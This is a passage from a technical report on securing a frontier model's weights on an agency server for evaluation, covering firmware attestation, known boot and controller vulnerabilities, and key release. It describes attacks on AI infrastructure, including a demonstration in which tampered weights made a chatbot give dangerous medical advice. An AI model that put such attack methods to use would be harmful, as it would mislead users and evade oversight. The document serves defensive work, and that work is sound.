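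When the server then starts, Secure Boot blocks any program not signed with an approved key. Measured boot, the process in the earlier example, lets the program start and records its hash in the TPM. The TPM only keeps this record and blocks nothing by itself, although Rajwade writes that it "refuses to validate the boot" if someone tampers with a GPU driver.

A receiving environment needs both mechanisms. Secure Boot blocks unapproved software without waiting for a remote verifier. The measured record gives the developer evidence it can check remotely, and on standard server firmware that evidence shows which signing keys Secure Boot accepts.

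Neither mechanism repairs anything. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) introduces a separate guide, SP 800-193, on protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting those that occur anyway, and recovering from them. NIST suggests that organisations also use the guide when planning purchases. TechTarget explains that, under the guide, the manufacturer authenticates an update and the machine's owner authorises it. One machine may need several independent roots of trust because a component such as a disk controller can have its own processor and firmware.

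HP's laptops in the NIST project could automatically restore damaged firmware to the last version HP had certified. This is valuable in an office, but on a server with a covered model it could bring back a version that the verifier no longer accepts. The server would then lose access to the key until somebody updated it. The agency should test this before the 30 days begin.

### Counting the firmware in one server

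Eclypsium claims that a single AI server can contain parts from dozens of vendors, each running its own firmware. The company has a commercial interest in a large number, but a rough count supports the general point. The hypothetical server below has eight GPUs, the accelerators that run the model, and a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor. Nvidia's *Document Revision History* shows that a DPU can also have its own management controller, with separate software.

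| Part | Devices with firmware | Signed evidence of that firmware? |
|---|---|---|
| Main board's system firmware | 1 | Yes, through the TPM |
| TPM | 1 | Yes |
| Processors | 2 | Yes |
| GPUs | 8 | Yes |
| Switches that link the GPUs | 4 | Yes |
| Network cards | 8 | Yes |
| DPU | 1 | Yes |
| DPU's management controller | 1 | No |
| Server's management controller | 1 | No |
| Switches that link cards to the processors | 4 | No |
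| Solid-state drives | 8 | No |
| Power supplies | 6 | No |
| **Total** | **45** | **25 yes, 20 no** |

The last column is an assumption about one configuration. Older network cards might not produce signed evidence, and some newer drives and management controllers do. The buyer has to ask about each device model, because malicious firmware on the 20 devices without signed evidence could report any version number.

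How the agency should handle each of those 20 depends on what it could reach. The two management controllers are the most urgent because they can restart the server, open a remote console and replace other firmware. A technician can read a controller's memory chip with separate equipment and compare the contents with the maker's original. For a covered model, though, the agency would do better to buy a server in which an independent root of trust checks the controller's firmware before it runs.

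The four switches carry data, possibly including the weights, between the processors and the other cards. Encrypting that traffic keeps a compromised switch from reading it. The server should also restrict which areas of memory each device can access. If the server encrypts everything before writing it to the drives, a drive with bad firmware can lose or corrupt the data but can't read it. The agency could also buy drives that support attestation, such as Seagate's, or remove any drives it doesn't need.

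Power supplies don't handle the model's data, so a serial-number check and a trusted supplier are probably enough. Requiring signed evidence from the power supplies would rule out a lot of hardware for little benefit.

Someone also has to collect the evidence from the 25 devices that can attest and confirm that it all comes from the same server. Superuser, an open-source infrastructure publication, reports that Nvidia is working with other developers on composite attestation, which would cover processors, GPUs, network cards and storage together. A model spread across several servers also depends on the network switches between them. OpenConfig's *TPM Enrollment and Attestation of Networking Devices for Device Owners* (2023) describes an open-source project that checks the TPM identities of such switches and gives them certificates from their owner.

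### Repairs and updates

If a GPU fails in the second week of the access window, a technician will replace it, and the server will no longer match its platform certificate. The next check will fail even though nobody has done anything wrong.

NIST's project tried three solutions. With the NSA's tool, the machine's owner issues a *delta certificate*, which records the change and refers to the manufacturer's original certificate. With Intel's system, an administrator uploads the new configuration and Intel's service generates new certificates. For Dell's servers, a Dell technician creates a new parts list, and the company signs it through the same authority that signed the first one.

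These methods are not equally good for a developer whose weights are on an agency's machine, because an agency that issues its own delta certificate is vouching for its own repair. The developer might accept that for a power supply but insist on the manufacturer's signature for a GPU or a management controller. Whichever method they choose, the new part should go through the same identity and firmware checks as the original parts before the server gets the key again.

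A firmware update needs similar preparation. The verifier should have the new reference value before installation and should stop accepting the old one soon after, especially if the update fixes a security flaw.

### Signing keys that should never have shipped

Secure Boot depends on a master key called the Platform Key, which controls the lists of approved and forbidden signers. Firmware companies put test keys in their sample code and expect each manufacturer to replace them, but many manufacturers did not.

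The security company Binarly found the problem in 2024 and named it PKfail. According to Binarly's *PKfail untrusted platform keys undermine Secure Boot on UEFI ecosystem*, more than 10% of the firmware images in its collection, which covered about a decade and tens of thousands of images, used an untrusted Platform Key. Among images from the most recent four years, the share was still 8%. Binarly identified 22 such keys, some with certificates containing the words "DO NOT TRUST", and almost 900 affected device models.

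Anyone with the private half of a Platform Key can approve malicious software on every machine that uses that key. Binarly found one in a public GitHub repository, in a file protected by a four-character password.

The warnings in the certificates had no effect because no software checked for them. CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that the standard verification process has no special check for such attributes. The flaw affected servers as well as home computers. Fujitsu confirmed it in its data-centre servers, and Supermicro said it had fixed its own. Phoenix Technologies, which writes firmware, told the center that every independent firmware vendor had at some point had a customer that failed to replace test keys.

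Later in 2024, TechSpot reported that new data from the researchers showed a wider problem than they had first described. *PKfail* (2024), a slide deck from the LABScon security conference, reported the discovery of a test key in Supermicro's management controllers. Binarly had already found in 2023 that several manufacturers had shipped products with leaked private keys for Intel Boot Guard, the feature that is supposed to anchor Secure Boot in the hardware.

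An acceptance test that checks only whether Secure Boot is on would pass all these machines. The tester should also read the Platform Key and reject any machine with a known test key. Measured boot helps too, because the TPM's record changes if an attacker uses a leaked key to add a new approved signer, and a verifier with a correct reference value can then refuse the server. If the verifier took its reference value from a machine with a test key, it would need a separate list of bad keys.

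### Flaws in management controllers

A management controller runs beneath the operating system, where most security tools can't observe it. In July 2026 the security company Lava reported that 36,872 of these controllers were reachable from the public internet, and that 24,650 of them sent password-derived data to anyone who asked, without requiring a login (Help Net Security, *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login*, 2026). An attacker could use that data to guess the password offline without triggering an alarm.

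Strong factory passwords gave less protection than they might seem to. Supermicro's consist of ten capital letters, which allows 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, combinations. Lava estimated that eight GPUs, about what an AI server contains, could try them all in an hour. HPE's shorter format took eight GPUs 32 seconds.

An agency would presumably keep a controller off the public internet, but a private network gives only partial protection. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* covers research presented at the 2026 DEF CON conference by HD Moore of the security company runZero, who disclosed 123 confirmed vulnerabilities across eight vendors. With them, an intruder could get into about one in three controllers on internal networks without cracking a password, up from about 12% before. The figure for internet-facing controllers was 21%. Some of the devices managed a million dollars' worth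 of GPU hardware.

These are reasons to change the factory passwords, switch off the old login protocol and limit which staff can reach the management network. Other flaws defeat the signature check. PurePC's *Hakerzy mogą zainfekować płyty główne serwerów Supermicro nieusuwalnymi wirusami*, a Polish news report, describes two that Binarly found in Supermicro's controllers. An attacker could rearrange a firmware image so that the controller checked the original signed parts but also installed malicious ones. One of the flaws bypassed Supermicro's earlier patch for the same kind of problem. Supermicro patched both, but Binarly warned that the new patches might not block every variant.

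Binarly later announced two more Supermicro flaws that let attackers install malicious controller firmware, and said such implants could survive the normal process of wiping a server for its next user. Binarly sells tools to detect these implants, but PurePC notes that CISA has added a flaw in another maker's controller to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first controller flaw on that list.

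For the access window, a valid signature on the controller's firmware is therefore not enough evidence. The agency needs an independent measurement of what the controller is running, and it should repeat that measurement if the server has had a previous user.

### Genuine parts with outdated firmware

Old software with a valid signature can be as useful to an attacker as a stolen key. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) reports 11 vulnerable *shims*, small programs that Microsoft signs so that Linux and other systems can start under Secure Boot. Some had flaws about a decade old, and Microsoft revoked all 11 on 9 June 2026.

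A machine could be at risk even if it had never used one of these shims. Help Net Security's *No one knows how many old shims can still bypass UEFI Secure Boot* (2026) explains that an attacker could bring an old shim, and any machine that trusted Microsoft's certificate would accept it. The certificate expired on 27 June, but expiry makes no difference to Secure Boot, so the machine keeps accepting the shim until it receives an updated list of forbidden programs.

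Updating the firmware list is awkward on a classified network with no outside connection, because somebody has to carry each new list in by hand. The acceptance test should therefore record the list's date as well as the firmware hashes. Reference values also need an end date, because a firmware version approved in May could be forbidden by June, even if nothing on the server has changed.

### Who handled the server after the factory

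For network equipment, a manufacturer's identity certificate establishes only where a device came from "as it left the factory", according to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft *Network Device Attestation Workflow* (2019). The draft suggests platform certificates for longer supply chains, such as those with resellers.

Platform certificates can reveal a swapped GPU, but they are unlikely to reveal an extra component that doesn't respond to the inventory tool, or that somebody opened a server, studied it and closed it again. NIST's project offers little help with either problem because it left out any protection that the customer can't verify electronically.

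Custody records can cover part of what remains. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a cloud operator can check whether a device passed through the supply chain as expected and is in the right data centre, but customers have little view of those processes. It recommends showing customers a few of the results, such as the vendor's certificate and verified serial numbers. A developer sending weights to an agency is in the customer's position and could also ask for shipping records and seal numbers. Unlike a chip's signature, these records depend on the reliability of the people who keep them.

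### The Nvidia and Eclypsium demonstration

In October 2026 Eclypsium and Nvidia gave an example of how an attacker could affect a model through the equipment around it. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports the finding that a compromise of AI infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it.

Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN story, describes Eclypsium's attack on an Nvidia computing platform. The scenario assumed an attacker on a network with access to a DPU or a management controller, and a server with certain security settings switched off. The researchers tampered with one model's weights to greatly increase the probability it assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home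 instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user had no sign of it.

Eclypsium sells the remedy, and it joined Nvidia's programme for startups in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025). Nvidia had launched its own security platform the month before the demonstration. Still, two independent hardware specialists reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. Nvidia said that the scenarios were not new to the industry and that strong memory protections can block the attack.

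Nvidia's reply makes the demonstration more useful to an agency by identifying something to check. Two striking answers do not show how often such an attack would succeed against a well-configured server. But a server with genuine parts, current firmware and an intact model file could still be open to this attack if somebody had left the protections off. The list of approved values should therefore include those settings, and the verifier should check them every time the server requests the key.

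## Verifying the software and the model that are running

A server can pass every acceptance test and still run the wrong program a week later. The developer's key service therefore needs current evidence about the operating system, the program that runs the model, the GPUs' firmware and the model file before it releases a key.

Two IETF documents set out how to collect and judge that evidence. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines the parties and the messages between them. *RFC 9711* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues) defines the Entity Attestation Token, a format for those messages. Both leave many options open because they have to suit everything from phones to routers. Two products can follow both documents and still be unable to read each other's reports, so an access agreement should name a *profile*, a document that fixes the options.

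### Who checks whom

RFC 9334 calls the server that has to prove its state the *attester*. It sends evidence to the *verifier*, whose result goes to the *relying party*. An *endorser*, usually the chipmaker, vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence, and a *reference value provider* supplies the approved measurements. One organisation can hold several of these roles, but an agency that ran the server, operated the verifier and supplied the reference values would be assessing itself.

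The evidence can take two routes. In the *background-check model*, the server sends its evidence to the developer's key service, which forwards it to a verifier and waits for the result. In the *passport model*, the server sends its evidence to the verifier first, receives a signed result and presents that result to the key service.

The passport model suits a classified server better because the revealing list of software versions can stay with a verifier inside the agency's network, and only the result has to leave. But the developer then relies on a verifier it can't inspect. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the verifier could first attest its own state to the relying party, here the developer. The developer would have to approve the verifier's software, but that should be a much smaller job than approving everything on the agency's server.

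### The check, step by step

| Step | What happens | Attack it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The verifier sends a fresh random number, or *nonce* | Replaying an old report from a time when the server was clean |
| Evidence | The processor and GPUs sign their measurements together with the nonce | Malicious software reporting a false version of itself |
| Certificates | The verifier traces each signature to the chipmaker's root certificate | Simulating a chip in software |
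| Revocation | The verifier asks whether the chipmaker has withdrawn any certificate | Signing false reports with a stolen key |
| Comparison | The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values | Running altered or outdated software |
| Signed result | The verifier signs its decision | Forging a pass |
| Secure channel | The developer opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested machine | Diverting the key to a different machine |

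The standard requires at least 64 bits of randomness in a nonce, which gives about 18 billion billion possible values, too many for an attacker to collect good reports for all of them in advance. On an isolated network, where a live challenge is awkward, the server could instead sign an *epoch ID*, a value that a trusted service sends to everyone at regular intervals. If the interval is an hour, a report can be almost an hour old and still count as fresh. Timestamps are a weaker option because many protected environments have no trustworthy clock of their own.

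Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine's state can change immediately after it signs an attestation report, so even a fresh report describes a past state. Attestation produces a continuous record only if somebody schedules repeated checks. Anand Kashyap, chief executive of the security vendor Fortanix, argues in a commentary for Federal News Network that attestation gives the official who authorises a classified system a "continuously generated" record, but Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes it as typically a one-time event at startup. An access agreement should therefore set an interval for repeating attestation.

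The revocation step matters because some certificates effectively never expire. In sample results that Intel (2026) publishes for its Trust Authority verification service, the GPU's certificate expires on 31 December 9999. Researchers have extracted signing keys from protected processors before, and if that happened to such a GPU, revoking its certificate would be the only practical way to invalidate it.

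During the comparison, the verifier should check settings as well as software. A token can report one of five debugging states, from enabled to permanently disabled. Each component has to report its own state, because debugging can be off on the processor but on for a GPU. The verifier should also reject the developer mode on Nvidia's GPUs, which keeps encryption on but opens the performance counters. An attacker could use those counters to infer what the GPU is doing.

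The token format allows four outcomes for a comparison: success, failure, not run, and measurement absent. The rule should require "success", because a rule that refuses only on "failure" would accept a server whose check crashed.

The last step deals with a *relay attack*, in which a compromised server passes off a clean machine's report as its own. To prevent this, the protected virtual machine creates its own pair of keys and includes the public key *pk* in what the processor signs:

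report = Sign(measurements, H(nonce ‖ *pk*))

The developer then encrypts the model's key with *pk*. If somebody relayed the report, only the clean machine can decrypt the model's key.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a related defence for a program whose evidence comes from a separate service on the same server. The program and the service each derive a secret from the machine they run on, and the service encrypts the nonce with its secret. A service on another machine derives a different secret, so decryption fails and exposes the relay.

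*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing reports certify what code is running but not where. Its design links the processor's report to evidence from a TPM that the infrastructure provider vouches for, so that both have to come from the same physical machine. A developer that has agreed to let its model run in a single guarded room has reason to want that link.

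### Tying the processor's report to the GPUs'

A GPU can't protect a model by itself. Intel's documentation describes the GPU as an incomplete protected environment that relies on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU to manage the data going in and out. The developer therefore needs evidence from both the GPU and the virtual machine, and evidence that they are part of the same system.

If nothing cryptographically links the two reports, an attacker can pair a report from an uncompromised processor with one from an uncompromised GPU in another server. Lundblade and colleagues recommend placing one signed token inside the other. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) applies the same idea by putting Nvidia's GPU report in a field of the processor's report, so Intel's signature covers both.

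The software that collects the GPU report must also be on the approved list, because malicious software in the virtual machine could nest a borrowed report. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the driver inside the virtual machine establishes a secret key with the GPU's firmware, and programs can use the GPU only after attestation succeeds. So the processor's report shows that the approved driver is running, and that driver checks the GPU at the other end of its own encrypted connection.

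Intel's service instead collects the processor's and GPU's evidence separately, checks the processor's part itself, sends the GPU's part to Nvidia, and combines the results in one token. A buyer should ask what ties the processor's evidence to the GPU's, since a shared nonce would not stop a relay attack.

The arrangement also depends on two companies' services. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel's doesn't issue a token, and the nonce may expire while the server waits. Intel offers a local verifier for GPUs, but it still fetches reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. An agency with an isolated network would have to import both regularly.

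### Extending the protection across many GPUs

A frontier model usually needs more memory than one GPU has. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, each with 183 gigabytes of usable memory. The combined 1,464 gigabytes has to hold the model's weights and the data for every conversation in progress. The GPUs constantly exchange partial results over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between them, and someone spying on that connection could learn about the model.

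| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one protected virtual machine | One, or all eight in a server | Up to eight |
| Traffic between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Traffic between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Processor required | Intel with TDX, or AMD with SEV | Intel with TDX, or AMD with SEV |

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV protect a virtual machine from its host. Nvidia recommends SEV-SNP, a newer version of SEV that also protects the memory's contents against tampering. An agreement should require SEV-SNP by name, because "AMD with SEV" would allow the older version. These processor reports don't cover AMD's or Intel's own AI accelerators, so an agency using those would need separate evidence from the accelerators themselves.

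Blackwell is a better choice than Hopper for a covered model, because Hopper's eight-GPU mode relies on attesting the four NVLink switches as well as the GPUs, and leaves the data between them readable to anyone who can tap the connection. But a chip's features can depend on drivers released after the chip itself. In a thread on Nvidia's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user with eight B200s could not get NVLink to work in confidential mode. Someone replied that support would come in a later release, and a user later confirmed that it worked with a newer driver. The agreement should therefore specify a driver version as well as a chip.

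Sources conflict on whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt it and that Blackwell does, while *C8s* (2026) describes memory encryption as a general feature of Nvidia's confidential mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against "basic" physical attacks, such as a probe on the connection to the processor, but not against sophisticated ones. A developer should get a written answer about memory encryption for the exact GPU model.

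The largest models run on several servers or on a whole rack. In *C8s*, a design for clusters, each server attests its processor and GPUs together and communicates with other servers over connections tied to that attestation. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 puts 72 GPUs in one rack, and Nvidia presents it as the first protected environment to cover a rack. However, a talk at the CC Summit (2026) in June called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

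Nvidia also offers AI labs a mode without a protected virtual machine, in which the tenant controls the host and its whole software stack. The tenant's administrators are trusted, but the owner of the building and machines is not. According to the vendor Super Protocol (2026), support for existing Grace Blackwell racks was announced on 21 October. This mode protects the weights from the agency if the developer rents machines in a government data centre, because the developer's own staff control the host. It doesn't if the agency is the tenant, because the trusted administrators then include people the developer wanted protection from.

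### Identifying the model

The processor's report covers the software that the virtual machine starts with. The weights are usually loaded later, so the report doesn't cover them unless the approved program hashes them and adds the result. Intel's TDX stores these later measurements in registers that work like the running value in a TPM.

A large model is a folder of many files. The developer can describe it with a manifest *M* that pairs each file's name with its hash:

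*M* = {(name₁, H(file₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(fileₙ))}

The developer signs *M*, and the program on the server recomputes the hashes before loading anything. A changed, missing or extra file makes the folder differ from the manifest. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool and a format for signing models this way.

The signature shows who approved the folder, but it doesn't identify the version, because last month's model also has a valid signature. If the agency is supposed to test a particular version, the agreement must include the hash of that version's manifest.

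A matching hash shows only that two files are identical, not that a model is safe. Its use is to tie a test result to the exact files tested, so that nobody can later claim the result for a different model.

The manifest should also include things outside the weights that affect the model's behaviour, such as the standing instructions, the filters, the tools the model can use and the settings that control how randomly it chooses words. If these differ, two servers with identical weights can give very different answers to the same dangerous question.

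Compression makes it harder to compare the tested model with the public release. Developers often store the weights in a less precise format so that the model runs faster, which changes their hashes. If the agency tests a 16-bit version and the company sells a 4-bit version, the hashes can't match, even though the company regards the two as the same model. The agency would have to ask for the 4-bit version or repeat some of its tests on the 4-bit version once it is on sale.

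### Who approves the reference values

The comparison step depends on a list, so whoever controls the list decides what the server may run. Choosing who controls it is probably the hardest decision in the design, because each candidate is well placed to judge only some of the software.

| Approver | What it can judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Its own firmware and drivers | Knows nothing about the developer's or the agency's programs |
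| Developer | The program that runs its model | Could approve software that records the agency's prompts |
| Agency | Its own testing tools and network | Could approve software that copies the weights |
| Independent assessor | Any program whose source code it can read | Needs time, security clearances and both sides' cooperation |

Chipmakers already publish reference values for their products. Nvidia has separate services for reference values, attestation and certificate status. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* includes a common format for reference values, which was still a draft in 2026. A match with a chipmaker's list shows that firmware is genuine, but a developer may also want to exclude genuine versions with known flaws.

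The strongest argument for an outside assessor is that it avoids duplicate audits. The Trusted Computing Group notes that nobody can audit every piece of software, and suggests one vetted audit that all of a vendor's customers rely on. The same approach could work for government access if agencies used one standard program to run models. The assessor could review that program once, before any access window opened, and then review only the changes.

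No single party can safely control the whole list. In a reasonable division, the chipmaker would decide the firmware values, the developer would set a minimum firmware version, and an assessor would review any program that handles both the weights and the prompts. The developer and the agency would both have to sign to add a value, but either could remove one alone. Either side could then react quickly to a newly discovered flaw. A developer could also stop an unwelcome evaluation by removing a value, so the agreement should require a stated reason and a quick review for each removal.

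### Connecting the hash to the source code

An assessor reads source code, but the server runs a compiled program, and the verifier sees only the compiled program's hash. Someone could show the assessor clean code and install a different program. A *reproducible build* makes such a substitution detectable. The developer specifies everything that affects compilation, including the compiler's version, the libraries and any dates embedded in the file. The assessor then compiles the code independently and should get the same hash.

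An assessor can rebuild the software on the developer's premises, so the code doesn't have to be published. The developer must set up the build process carefully, though. The Gemini pilot fell short because of the signing key in each build, and supplying that key separately after the build might have avoided the problem.

A public log addresses the separate risk that a company shows inspectors a good version of a program and quietly sends a malicious version to one customer. The company adds the hash of every approved program to a list that it can extend but not edit. The log hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single root value remains, which it signs. To prove that a program is among *n* entries, the log supplies about log₂ *n* hashes, or 20 for a million entries. A verifier can refuse any program without such a proof.

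The log could still show different lists to different people, so independent observers need to compare the signed roots they receive. A log prevents the operator from hiding a bad version afterwards, but, as the Trusted Computing Group concedes, it doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software.

A classified agency may not want to publish even the hashes of its testing tools. It could instead keep a closed log and give the developer and the assessor a copy of each signed root. They could then detect later edits to the log without learning what the tools do.

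### Systems from Apple, Google and Anthropic

The best-known use of a public software log in AI is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request for particular servers and sends it only if they can attest that they are running software listed in Apple's log. Apple publishes the software images for researchers to inspect and has removed the remote-login tools that administrators would normally use. This design protects well against hidden prompts. But Apple makes the phone, the chip and the software and runs the service, and it has published source code for only some components.

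Google's Private AI Compute, introduced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own accelerators inside a protected environment, which attests itself before a user's device sends anything. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and concluded that it strongly limited the exposure of users' data unless Google as a whole decided otherwise. That exception matters to an agency with classified prompts, which may worry less about a rogue engineer than about the company itself.

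Both services protect users' data from the operator. The access window also requires protecting the weights from whoever runs the server. *Confidential Inference Systems*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, covers both kinds of protection. In its design, the weights and prompts stay encrypted until they reach a protected environment. A related design from Anthropic uses a small loader program that accepts only code signed by the company's secured build system. Neither design is a finished service, so they offer less evidence than Apple's system about how well the approach works in daily use.

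In all three cases, the company that writes the software also decides which versions are acceptable. That may be good enough for a consumer who already trusts Apple with their phone. But in a government evaluation, the developer and the government each have secrets to keep from the other, and copying one of these systems unchanged would let the developer choose the reference values.

### What the protection costs in speed

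Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran each test twice on the same server, once with protection on and once with it off. Nvidia has published similar tests on its newer B300. "Tokens" in the table are the word fragments a model reads and writes.

| Hardware | Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 1.5% |
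| 8 B200s | The same | About 3% |
| 8 B200s | The same model, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | 14.4% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B on standard, unpatched software | 34–39% |
| 8 B200s | Training two models of about 40 billion parameters | 10–13% |
| B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 2.0–7.5% |
| B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out | 1.0–3.6% |

Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Its own results include a 7.5% loss with 128 simultaneous requests, so the 98% figure describes a favourable case. Both companies have an interest in reporting small losses, but their results for well-configured servers are broadly consistent.

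The large performance losses come mostly from software. Protection adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor sends the GPU a piece of work. In one test, the program sent about 185 pieces of work for each step of text generation, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51 milliseconds. Recording many pieces of work and sending them together removes most of that delay. Patches to the software that serves the model address another large delay, which comes from copying each new token back to the processor. On a single GPU with patches, the performance loss was close to zero in most tests and 6.5% in the worst.

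Encrypting the traffic between GPUs slows the connection by roughly 10% to 18%, and software can't remove this slowdown. The effect on the model's speed depends on how often the GPUs exchange data. They do so most intensively while the model processes a prompt, so a test with short answers slows down proportionally more. An agency running thousands of multiple-choice questions might lose over a tenth of its throughput. Long cyber exercises should lose much less, and with 32,000 tokens of input Asad and Grunseid could not distinguish the loss from noise.

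The difference in speed could determine whether an evaluation fits in the access window. Testing that would take 20 days at full speed takes 20.6 days with a 3% loss and almost 31 days with a 35% loss. The agency should measure the loss on its own setup in advance and restart the server before each run. Asad and Grunseid once recorded a 16% loss on a workload whose true loss was 2%, because earlier tests had left the GPU in a bad state.

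Loading the model is also slower. Data moved from processor to GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second with protection on and 51.6 with it off. At those rates, loading a terabyte of weights over a single connection would take just under five minutes with protection and about 20 seconds without it. The difference hardly matters if the model is loaded once a day. The tests did not measure the time for attestation itself or the slowdown from spreading a model across several servers, so figures for the largest models are still missing.

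### One GPU with unapproved firmware

Suppose an agency's server has eight B200s, numbered 0 to 7, and a technician replaced GPU 5 yesterday with a spare. The developer has approved one firmware version, which ends in 35. The spare has an older one, ending in 28. The server now asks for the model's key, and the verifier's result contains the following (the older version number is invented, and the rest follows the format of Intel's sample):

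| Check | The other seven GPUs | GPU 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and nonce | Valid | Valid |
| Certificate status | Good | Good |
| Firmware version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | 97.00.D9.00.28 |
| Match with Nvidia's values for that version | Success | Success |
| On the developer's approved list | Yes | No |

This server could still pass Nvidia's overall check. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that the verifier reads the firmware version from the GPU's report and fetches Nvidia's reference values for that version, so genuine old firmware matches unless Nvidia has withdrawn those values. Intel's documentation recommends the overall result as the main field to check, but a key service that checked only this field would release the key. The developer's rule must also check each GPU's firmware version.

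Under that rule, the key service does not release the key. The simplest fix is to update GPU 5 and repeat the check on all eight GPUs, which might take a few hours.

A spare with newer firmware than the approved version would be harder to deal with, because the agency might not be able to downgrade it. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that Hopper servers with firmware 1.8.0 or later can't return to 1.7.1 or earlier. The developer would then have to review the new version, or the agency would have to find another GPU.

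If the evaluation can't wait, the agency could start a virtual machine with only four of the approved GPUs. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, four B200s ran MiniMax-M2.7 at 94% of the speed of eight. But four have only 732 gigabytes of memory in total, so a larger model would not fit.

The developer could also make an exception and add the older version to the list for a few days. This is reasonable if the newer version only fixed a fan controller, but it would be reckless if the update fixed a flaw that exposes memory. Someone has to read the newer version's release notes before deciding, and both sides should sign the exception and give it an end date.

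An invalid signature on GPU 5's report, or measurements that don't match Nvidia's values, would rule out any exception. The agency should then disconnect the GPU and keep it for investigation without wiping it, since wiping could destroy evidence of tampering. If Nvidia's service doesn't respond, the check has not run, so the server should try again with a new nonce and the developer should withhold the key until it gets a result.

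## Holding the keys that unlock the model

Withholding a key protects the weights only if nobody at the agency can get the key some other way. The developer and the agency therefore have to agree on who stores it, who can order its release and how long each release lasts.

### Two layers of keys

The developer creates a random 256-bit *data key*, *k*, encrypts the weights with it, and then encrypts the data key with a *master key*, *m*. The master key stays in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request but does not release them.

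encrypted model = Enc(*k*, weights), wrapped key = Enc(*m*, *k*)

The second layer is there because an HSM is slow. The weights of a large model can fill a terabyte, so the HSM handles only the 32-byte data key. The developer can send the encrypted model and the wrapped key weeks before the window opens, because both are useless without the master key. If several agencies receive the model, each copy should have its own keys so that the developer can cut off one agency without affecting the others.

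Replacing the master key is quick, since the developer only has to re-encrypt the 32-byte data key. That doesn't help against a thief who already has the data key. The developer would have to re-encrypt the weights with a new data key, and the thief could still read any copy encrypted with the old one.

Apart from the key vault, most of the software for running protected models is free. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* describes an open-source set of these programs, which reached general release in May 2026. The set doesn't include a key vault because that needs dedicated hardware.

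### From request to decrypted model

The sequence below follows Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, with an HSM as the key store.

| Message | Route | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted model, wrapped key and signed manifest | Developer to server | The server checks the developer's signature |
| Request for a key | Server to key service | The key service checks that it knows this server |
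| Nonce | Key service to server | The nonce is new and works only once |
| Processor and GPU reports, with the nonce and a fresh public key | Server to key service, then to verifier | The verifier checks signatures, revocation and reference values |
| Signed result, in the form of a token | Verifier to key service, then to server | The key service checks the verifier's signature |
| Token and the name of the key wanted | Server to key service | The key service applies the developer's release policy |
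| Wrapped key and the server's public key | Key service to HSM | The HSM checks that the key service may use this master key |
| Data key, encrypted for the server | HSM to key service, then to server | Only the attested server can decrypt it |

The server then decrypts the weights inside protected memory, compares them with the manifest and starts answering prompts.

A server can pass attestation and still not get the key. In Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer writes a release policy, and the key service checks the requester's identity as well as the verifier's result. The policy could, for example, prohibit release before Monday or allow only one server to hold the key at a time.

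In the table, the HSM encrypts the data key directly for the attested server, so the key service never has a readable copy. In Nvidia's description, the key service fetches the key and delivers it, which could briefly leave the key readable in the service's memory. A developer should ask which method a product uses, because a key service connected to a network is easier to break into than an HSM.

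The agency can test the whole exchange before the developer risks a real key. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* recommends releasing a harmless sample key to an approved machine, then confirming that the key service withholds it when someone changes the software image, turns off the GPU's protected mode or lets a certificate expire. If the HSM is unreachable, the server should stay locked.

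Companies already sell arrangements of this kind. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI use the technology to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. Fortanix quotes an engineer at the voice company ElevenLabs, who says it lets government bodies run the company's models on their own servers. Both accounts come from vendors, and neither describes a customer with the resources of an intelligence agency trying to extract the weights.

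### Who holds the master key

| Holder | Who can stop access | Who could misuse the key |
|---|---|---|
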